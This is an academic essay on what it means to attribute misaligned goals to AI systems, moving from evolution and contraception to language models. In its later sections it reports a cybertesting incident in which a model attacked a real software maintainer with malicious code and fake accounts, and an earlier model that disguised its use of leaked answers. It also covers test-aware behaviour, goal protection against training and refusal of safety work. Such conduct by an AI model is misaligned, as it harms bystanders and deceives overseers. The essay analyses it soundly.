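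A couple who use contraception therefore get what their desire is for, even though it doesn't serve its further functions. Nothing in them has malfunctioned, and they needn't have any false beliefs. For a super-rationalist, by contrast, failing to reproduce as much as possible would be a failure of the mind. Papineau says that even if a bad digestive system partly caused this, the super-rationalist would have wrongly assumed that it worked.

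However, even a super-rationalist might use contraception. Suppose a couple could raise two children with a 90% chance each of surviving to adulthood, or five with a 30% chance each. On average, two births would give them 1.8 surviving children and five would give them 1.5, so super-rationalists would use contraception after the second. Deciding to have no children, when one could easily raise them and isn't helping relatives instead, is much better evidence that someone isn't a super-rationalist.

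According to Papineau, selection sometimes counteracts the effects of our desires by giving us false beliefs. Kingsbury discusses the claim that women who have given birth remember labour as less painful than it was. If this is true, the false memory could make another pregnancy more likely without changing the desire to avoid pain.

Papineau's stopping point depends on a choice about which system to consider. He concedes that if we treated someone's beliefs about possible sexual partners as part of a larger system for conceiving children, those beliefs would represent possible co-conceivers. He says we have to count only the system of beliefs and desires to get definite contents. This seems reasonable for people, because their planning is organised around desires. Someone who wants sex works out how to have it, and may take care not to conceive.

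### Whether human desires misgeneralized

Papineau's account distinguishes what a desire is for from its further functions. People seek sex and sweet things as their ancestors did, but in different surroundings. These desires exist because they led to descendants, which is their further function, and people now satisfy them in ways that don't. Even among our ancestors, the desire for sex was for sex and not for reproduction, so the human goal never shifted from one to the other.

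Choosing to have no children counts as goal misgeneralization under the definition that Langosco and colleagues use, if we treat fitness as the reward. It doesn't count under Shah and colleagues' definition, because that definition refers to what designers intended and natural selection has no intentions.

The comparison with the coin agent is also limited. Our ancestors couldn't perceive gene copies and had no concept of them, so no brain state could easily have been a desire for them. Gene copies are therefore more like the coin agent's reward, which it never observed, than like the coin, which appeared on the screen. Human history is decent evidence that a selection process won't give creatures a desire for something they can't register, but weaker evidence about whether an agent will come to want something it can see.

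### Sotala's argument about fitness

Sotala's post sets out the argument he opposes roughly as follows:

1. Evolution optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans don't explicitly optimize for it. They use contraception, for example.
3. So if we optimize an AI for something, such as human values, we shouldn't expect it to optimize explicitly for that thing.

He considers the first premise technically incorrect and the second at least misleading. On his account, selection at any given time favours certain traits, which are in an important sense random, and it may later favour others. Selection favours the trait itself, and fitness is a measure we can calculate of how strongly it does so. The post's alternative title, *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, states his more hopeful conclusion.

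Suppose that half of a population inherits a desire for children as well as for sex, and the other half inherits only the desire for sex. Without contraception, both groups have two surviving children per person on average (counting each child once), so neither group grows relative to the other. With contraception, suppose that those who want children average 2.2 and the others 1.8. Then, if children resemble their parents,

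new share = old share × (group average ÷ population average) = 0.5 × (2.2 ÷ 2) = 0.55

We can calculate from the averages how fast the desire for children spreads, although nobody in the population is aiming for 2.2 children. The example also shows how selection can change direction. The desire for children made no difference to how many children people had until contraception separated sex from reproduction.

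Sotala's view of fitness has some support among specialists. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) argues that, on each of four major definitions, fitness measures the intensity of selection, so the basic theory of evolution doesn't need to mention fitness. Philosophers disagree about how to define selection, though. Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, explains that some definitions require differences in fitness while others require a trait to play a causal role.

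Sotala seems right that natural selection has no objective apart from the traits it favours. But the desire for sex spread because it led to children, so on the selected-effects account, producing children is one of that desire's functions, whether or not we call fitness a target. His argument corrects how people describe evolution, but the object of a desire can still differ from the reason the desire exists.

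A commenter on Sotala's post takes a similar position. The commenter accepts most of Sotala's factual claims and agrees that calling fitness "the objective" is sloppy shorthand, but still thinks natural selection is a reasonable analogy for a trained system whose goal differs from the one used to train it.

Some of Sotala's supporters extend his point to reinforcement learning. They argue that the return measures how strongly training reinforces a path and isn't the agent's goal. They also cite experiments in which agents learned good policies from fixed recordings of behaviour, even when every reward label was zero or had the wrong sign. On this view, we should predict an agent's behaviour from what it did in training. The mouse that always ran to the top right-hand corner for its cheese was therefore acting consistently with its training when it ran there and there was no cheese.

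But the mouse was also running to the cheese throughout training, and if we describe its behaviour that way, it changed. Similarly, our ancestors had sex and had children, and people who use contraception continue the first pattern but interrupt the second. So looking at past behaviour instead of reward doesn't tell us which pattern will continue unless we also know what guided the behaviour.

Others question whether humans are a fair example. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* points out that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, which far outnumber us. A single species can show that a mismatch is possible, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often one will happen. *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* questions whether selection favours a larger share of the species rather than a larger absolute number of descendants. A commenter replies that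 textbooks derive natural selection from absolute fitness and restate it in terms of relative fitness when population size is constant. By absolute numbers, humans, now more than eight billion, have done very well so far despite contraception.

One speaker in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* expects this success to end. He asks why people would keep DNA at all if another format suited them better. His opponent, Simplicia, replies that engineers train systems for very specific tasks all the time and get what they trained for. She is right about situations like those in training, where the coin agent also got its coins, but the analogy is about what happens when the situation changes.

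### Learning within a life

Natural selection works on genes, but many human desires come from learning. Our ancestors a million years ago did not want ice cream, for example. If learning creates functions of its own, as Papineau allows, then someone who loves ice cream and never has children has not left any purpose of that desire unfulfilled. But if learning only passes on the functions of the reward system, as Roloff suggested about drug use, reproduction may still be one of the desire's purposes.

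This affects which process we should compare with training. Replying to CuriousApe11 (2023) in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, Steven Byrnes says that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, including its reward function, which then runs during a person's life. He contrasts this with the view of Steven Pinker and others that learning within a life matters less, and says Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to that view. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* similarly argues that human values form by principles not very different from those of deep learning.

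If Byrnes is right, natural selection corresponds to the engineers who write the reward function, and a childhood corresponds to training. The brain rewards sweet tastes, so children learn to want sweet things. This goal matches the reward, but the brain rewards sweetness even when the food isn't nutritious. Sugarless candy would then be an example of a badly chosen reward, not of a wrong goal learned from a correct reward. The same may be true of contraception, if the brain rewards sex whether or not it leads to conception.

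Timing also supports this comparison for sweets. A child tastes the sweetness within seconds of eating something, so learning can easily connect the two. The number of her descendants isn't settled until long afterwards, and her brain never receives the total. Natural selection can still favour traits that raised that number over many generations, but she can't learn from selection to pursue a higher number.

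### What a designer adds

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that training is more like breeding dogs than natural selection, because designers choose both the environments and the rewards. People bred dogs to get on with humans. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower baseline levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, and they respond strongly to human faces. Still, according to the reply, this is only somewhat reassuring, because superintelligent dogs might decide that humans weren't good enough owners and replace them with better ones.

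The reply also argues that training has two advantages over breeding. A breeder has to wait for useful variation to appear, while gradient descent adjusts every weight on each example. A network can also represent complex ideas, including what its developers want, whereas people took thousands of years to arrive at the concept of genetic fitness. An agent with the right concept could in principle want the right thing, though the reply accepts that having the concept doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on it.

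Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that gradient descent and natural selection both adjust inner parameters blindly to produce some outward behaviour. So they don't think control over training makes engineers much like designers. A breeder can choose which dogs have puppies without knowing what is going on in any dog's brain.

A breeder's intention creates a goal that the animal can fail to acquire, whereas evolution created no such goal for us. But on the selected-effects account, her intention affects what the animal's states are for, and so the content of its desires, only by influencing which animals breed. If she wants loyal dogs and breeds the ones that wag their tails at her, she may get dogs that aren't loyal but whose friendliness is for earning her approval.

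A breeder or an engineer can also deliberately create cases that separate a proxy from the intended goal. Our ancestors encountered by chance some cases that separated sex from reproduction, since they could have sex during pregnancy, when it couldn't lead to another conception. They still evolved a desire for sex, perhaps because sex on those occasions did little to reduce their reproductive success. An engineer can make such cases more common and penalize pursuit of the proxy more heavily, but only if she thinks of those cases.

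## Attributing misaligned goals to current language models

The coin agent had one task and one reward throughout its training. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through several kinds of training in turn, and each kind favours different effects. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the first two. In the first, the model reads the start of an existing text and predicts what comes next. For example, gradient descent raises the probability that the model continues "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own" with "way". In the second, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. Developers now usually add a third stage, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and receives a reward when its result passes a check.

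Users also give these models goals. One user asks for help with a bug and the next wants a holiday plan, so a language model has a reason to represent its goal separately, which the coin agent did not. A claim that a model has a misaligned goal could therefore be about its current task or about a standing tendency in its weights, such as how much it cares about people the task doesn't mention. People usually worry about the standing tendency.

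### Which stage gives a goal its content

Suppose a model has an internal state that registers what its user wants. While the model was learning to predict text, this state helped because people's wants affect what they say next. During instruction training, it helped by leading to answers that raters liked. In the third stage, it helped only when giving people what they wanted also passed the check. The state therefore persisted for a different reason in each stage, and each reason suggests a different account of what the state is for.

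Biologists face the same problem with feathers, which probably spread at first because they kept animals warm and only later because they helped them fly. Peter Godfrey-Smith has proposed that a trait's function depends on the recent selection that has maintained it. By that rule, the last training stage that made a difference to a model's internal state would determine that state's function.

It is hard to tell which stage that was. If a stage did not change the relevant weights, the state may have been irrelevant to the reward in that stage, or it may already have been doing what the reward favoured. Engineers could distinguish the two by disturbing the weights slightly and seeing whether more training of that kind restores them. If it does, what that stage rewarded is arguably part of the state's function. Several stages might pass this test, and the state would then have several functions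 even before we ask which effect in each causal chain counts as the function.

### What a model takes from human text

Language models also start with concepts that people have used for centuries, so perhaps they inherit the content of those concepts. Cappelen and Dever imagine SmartCredit, a network that learned to score loan applicants by matching the scores human assessors had given in millions of old cases. Trained on other data, the same program might have rated people's politics. They start from the idea that SmartCredit's scores are about credit risk because of this causal history.

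An experiment with the board game Othello gives some support to the idea that a network trained on text can learn about more than text. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without the rules or a description of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that classifiers could then identify from the model's activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. But the moves so far completely determine the board, so the contents "this square is black" and "these moves imply a black square" coincide perfectly, as the coin and the end of the level did.

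Even if a model's concepts get their content from human text, its goals need not. A model has to represent greed to predict what a miser in a novel will say next, but that doesn't make the model greedy. So human text may determine what a model's concept of harm is about, while later training determines whether the model does anything to avoid harm.

### The July 2026 incident

The two seem to have diverged in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that examines advanced models. The institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise whose aim was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off. In the most serious case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code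 to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise, into accepting it. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

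During the exercise, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as though the designers had invented them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August the institute was still unsure how far the model believed the scenario was fictional. If the model did believe this, the simplest explanation is that it wanted to solve an exercise and mistook a stranger for part of it.

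A model can have decent reasons for such a mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which evaluators told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The institute's replays tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known its real situation.

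### Replaying the incident

When a model works on a task for a long time, software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They first replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. Then they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. From each edited summary, they either let the model continue the task or asked it about the situation. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of any actions the model tried to take.

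After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that continuing would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 edits in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. If it had a one in ten chance of stopping in each run, it would continue in all 25 only about 7% of the time.

The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. The model stopped in 22 of 25 runs but continued in the other three.

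| Explanation | What it predicts | Fit with the replays |
|---|---|---|
| It took the maintainer for part of the exercise | It stops once it learns that he or she is real | Poor, since it continued in every run with 16 edits |
| It wanted to harm the maintainer | It continues even when forbidden | Poor, since it mostly stopped |
| It wanted to finish the exercise and gave little weight to bystanders | It continues unless something rules the attack out | Good |
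| Its reasoning favoured whatever conclusion let it finish | It continues and finds reasons to think that the maintainer is simulated | Good |

Working from the same edited summaries, the model answered that a real person would be harmed, so it had the information and could use it for at least one purpose. This counts against a possible defense of the first explanation, that the model didn't believe the edited summary, even though the maintainer really was simulated in the replays.

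It is harder to say whether the model believed its answers. An ordinary belief can be used for many purposes. Someone who believes a gun is loaded will say so and also keep her finger off the trigger. Mythos 5 used the information to answer questions but apparently not to decide what to do. Perhaps it thought about harm only when a question prompted it to. Of the runs in which models continued attacking, only 11% to 57%, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

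Whether a model shows a gap between its answers and its conduct also depends on how the question is worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, including Mythos 5.

### Reasoning towards a convenient conclusion

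Järviniemi and colleagues favour a version of the last explanation in the table, which they call "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's responses, relied on the project containing a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files too. Another, circular argument was that the exercise must have a solution and every other route looks blocked, so the designers must control the maintainer.

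All the bad arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable models from the same company. The researchers infer that the cause was a bias towards finishing the task rather than a lack of ability. The comparison between models is good evidence for this. The fact that the bad arguments all supported the same conclusion is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real, and readers are less likely to notice bad arguments for a true conclusion.

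Papineau's account of useful false beliefs, such as a soldier's belief that he won't be injured, fits the case rather well. The researchers suggest that training may have favoured reasoning whose conclusions let a task continue. If so, the thought "this person is simulated" could have had the special purpose of keeping the model working. Its content would still be that the person was simulated, and it would still be false, provided the model also used the thought for something else. If the thought only allowed the model to take the next step, it was closer to a permission than to a belief.

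The researchers concede that their evidence about the cause is indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. They also rely heavily on what the model wrote while reasoning, which may not reflect what drove its behaviour.

In some of the original exercises, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the prohibited route in seven of the ten runs with such instructions. It may have disregarded the rule, or it may have guessed correctly that the rule was a mistake.

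None of this supports the idea that the model had a secret aim of its own. Anthropic took a similar view of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of its findings, an early version accidentally saw answers it wasn't supposed to see. It submitted one and widened its stated margin of error to look less suspicious. Anthropic was "fairly confident" that such behaviour was an unwanted way of solving the user's task rather than the pursuit of a hidden goal.

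The misalignment in the July incident was probably the model's failure to consider whether a target belonged to the exercise. Suppose that its training exercises took place on sealed networks, as one would expect. Everything the model could reach then belonged to the exercise, so "attack whatever leads to the data" and "attack whatever leads to the data and belongs to the exercise" would have earned the same reward. A real bystander would be the first case to distinguish the two goals, as a coin on a ledge would be for the coin agent. Unlike the coin agent, though, Mythos 5 could state the difference between the goals when asked.

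### How far trained goals extend

If a model can describe the right conduct without following it, developers need to know which kinds of training get it to act on what it describes. Kutasov and colleagues tested several on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated its own misconduct in a set of fictional dilemmas, even though advising and acting are quite different tasks. Training it directly on cases like those in the test also improved its test score, but not its results in separate audits.

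The second result is what we would expect if the model had learned something narrow that coincided with good conduct on those cases. The first suggests that training can sometimes use concepts the model already has, so that the model doesn't have to learn each case separately. It doesn't show which goal the advice training produced, because a model would have passed with either "do what a wise adviser would recommend" or "avoid harm" as its goal.

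Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated exercises. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor Mythos 5.1 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. When Mythos 5 didn't try, it was mainly because of practical obstacles, while the newer Claude models mainly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope.

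According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, but the institute can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised a test. A model with the goal "avoid harm" and a model with the goal "avoid harm when someone may be checking" would behave the same way in any test they recognised. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, so its bad behaviour is easier to interpret than its successors' good behaviour.

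*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of its audits of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity connected an awareness of being tested to a choice it made. That was up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior. Without one, we can't tell how much to discount the good results.

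### A goal protected from training

Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, found in October 2026 that the model GLM-5.3 sometimes considers, unprompted, how its conduct in training will affect later models. It appeared to be trying to preserve goals that it thought its developers wanted. Apollo worries that a model could protect bad goals in the same way.

A goal that a model hides from training is awkward for teleosemantics. Imagine a model that wants everyone to take up chess. To stop training from removing this desire, the model gives helpful answers and never mentions chess. The desire survives because it leads to helpful answers, and it has never led anyone to play. On a simple selected-effects theory, the desire would therefore be for giving helpful answers, or perhaps just for its own survival. Every desire protected this way would be for the same thing, and no model could hide a bad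 goal from training, because a goal hidden this way would count as a good one.

Millikan has a better answer. If training preserved general machinery for forming and fulfilling goals, the desire about chess can get its content in the same way as the desire to climb Everest backward. On this account, though, the training record can't show that the protected goal is about chess. We would need evidence that the model has the general machinery and that the goal uses the same concept of chess as the rest of its thinking.

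In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen instead asks which motivations training would favour. A motivation gains influence over a model when it leads to behaviour that training rewards. Wanting reward can do this, as can a patchwork of narrower drives that together produce rewarded behaviour. A model could also want something quite different and behave well in order to have influence later, as the chess lover does. This approach is useful for listing possible motivations, but all of them could leave the same training record, so choosing between them requires a view about which are simpler or easier for training to reach.

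### Interpretationism

One response is to stop looking for a goal behind the behaviour. According to interpretationism, having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways that are best explained by attributing them. On this view, a system's history is only evidence of what it wants, so an accidental duplicate of Claude would want whatever Claude wants.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial question is whether a language model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be their best explanation. They find the behaviour of such models in games suggestive but not decisive. Their paper dates from 2024, when models rarely worked for long on their own, and the case for attributing goals is stronger now. In the July incident, Mythos 5 kept looking for new ways to get the data after others had failed, and someone who knew only that it was trying to get the data could have predicted much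 of this behaviour.

The conflict between the model's answers and its conduct is a harder problem for an interpretationist. If we must also explain why it says that an attack would be harmful, then neither "it cares about bystanders" nor "it doesn't" fits all the behaviour. We could say that it cares a little, or that it cares when answering questions but not when working. The second describes the data better, but if we can attribute a different desire for each kind of situation, the attribution stops predicting anything new.

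### What a claim about a misaligned goal has to show

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on whether AI systems scheme with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory, and that research on scheming risks repeating these mistakes. A transcript in which a model creates fake accounts is the kind of anecdote the paper warns about.

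The institute largely addressed the first two complaints by repeating its replays, testing several models and systematically varying what the model knew. Counting how often such behaviour occurs also helps. After its earlier incidents, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. The model had no opportunity to behave this way in a great many of those transcripts, so it would be wrong to treat the result as a rate of one in a hundred million.

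The complaint about theory remains, because the theories require different things of someone who says "this model has misaligned goal G".

| Theory | What the claim has to show | Main difficulty with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | The model has a state that its other parts use to bring about G, and training preserved such machinery because it fulfilled goals | Several stages of training may each have preserved it for a different reason |
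| Papineau | G is the result for which training favoured the desire, whatever beliefs it combined with | G may have coincided with the intended result |
| Dretske and Schroeder | G, or the representation of G, drove the model's learning | Users normally meet a model whose weights no longer change |
| Butlin | Training selected the model's outputs for their contribution to cumulative reward | This yields the same goal for every model that learned from the same reward |
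| Shah and colleagues | In a new situation, the model capably does what G requires and not what its designers intended | Other goals may fit the same behaviour |
| Interpretationism | G explains the model's stable behaviour better than rival goals do | What it says and what it does may point to different goals |

Applying the first two theories requires evidence about training that outsiders seldom have. Järviniemi and colleagues had full access to the model's reasoning and still couldn't say what training had rewarded. Claims about what Mythos 5 was selected to want should therefore be more tentative than claims about what it tends to do.

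Researchers should say which rival explanations they have excluded, even when their claim is only about a model's tendencies. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases. But two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Opus 4.5, often refused to help with safety-related work. A model might refuse because it wants to hold back safety research or because it finds the request suspicious, so refusals alone don't favour the first explanation over the second.

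When the evidence fits two descriptions of a model's goals, how much to weaken a claim depends on what the descriptions have in common. It may be impossible to tell whether Mythos 5 "gave too little weight to bystanders" or "reasoned its way past them in order to finish," and for such a model there may be no fact about which is right. But both descriptions imply that it would act badly again in a similar exercise. They differ mainly in the remedy they suggest, since better training in weighing evidence would help more with the second. By contrast, "it avoids harm" and "it avoids harm when it suspects a test" predict different behavior once people are using the model, so someone whose evidence shows only that one or the other is true shouldn't report that the model avoids harm.
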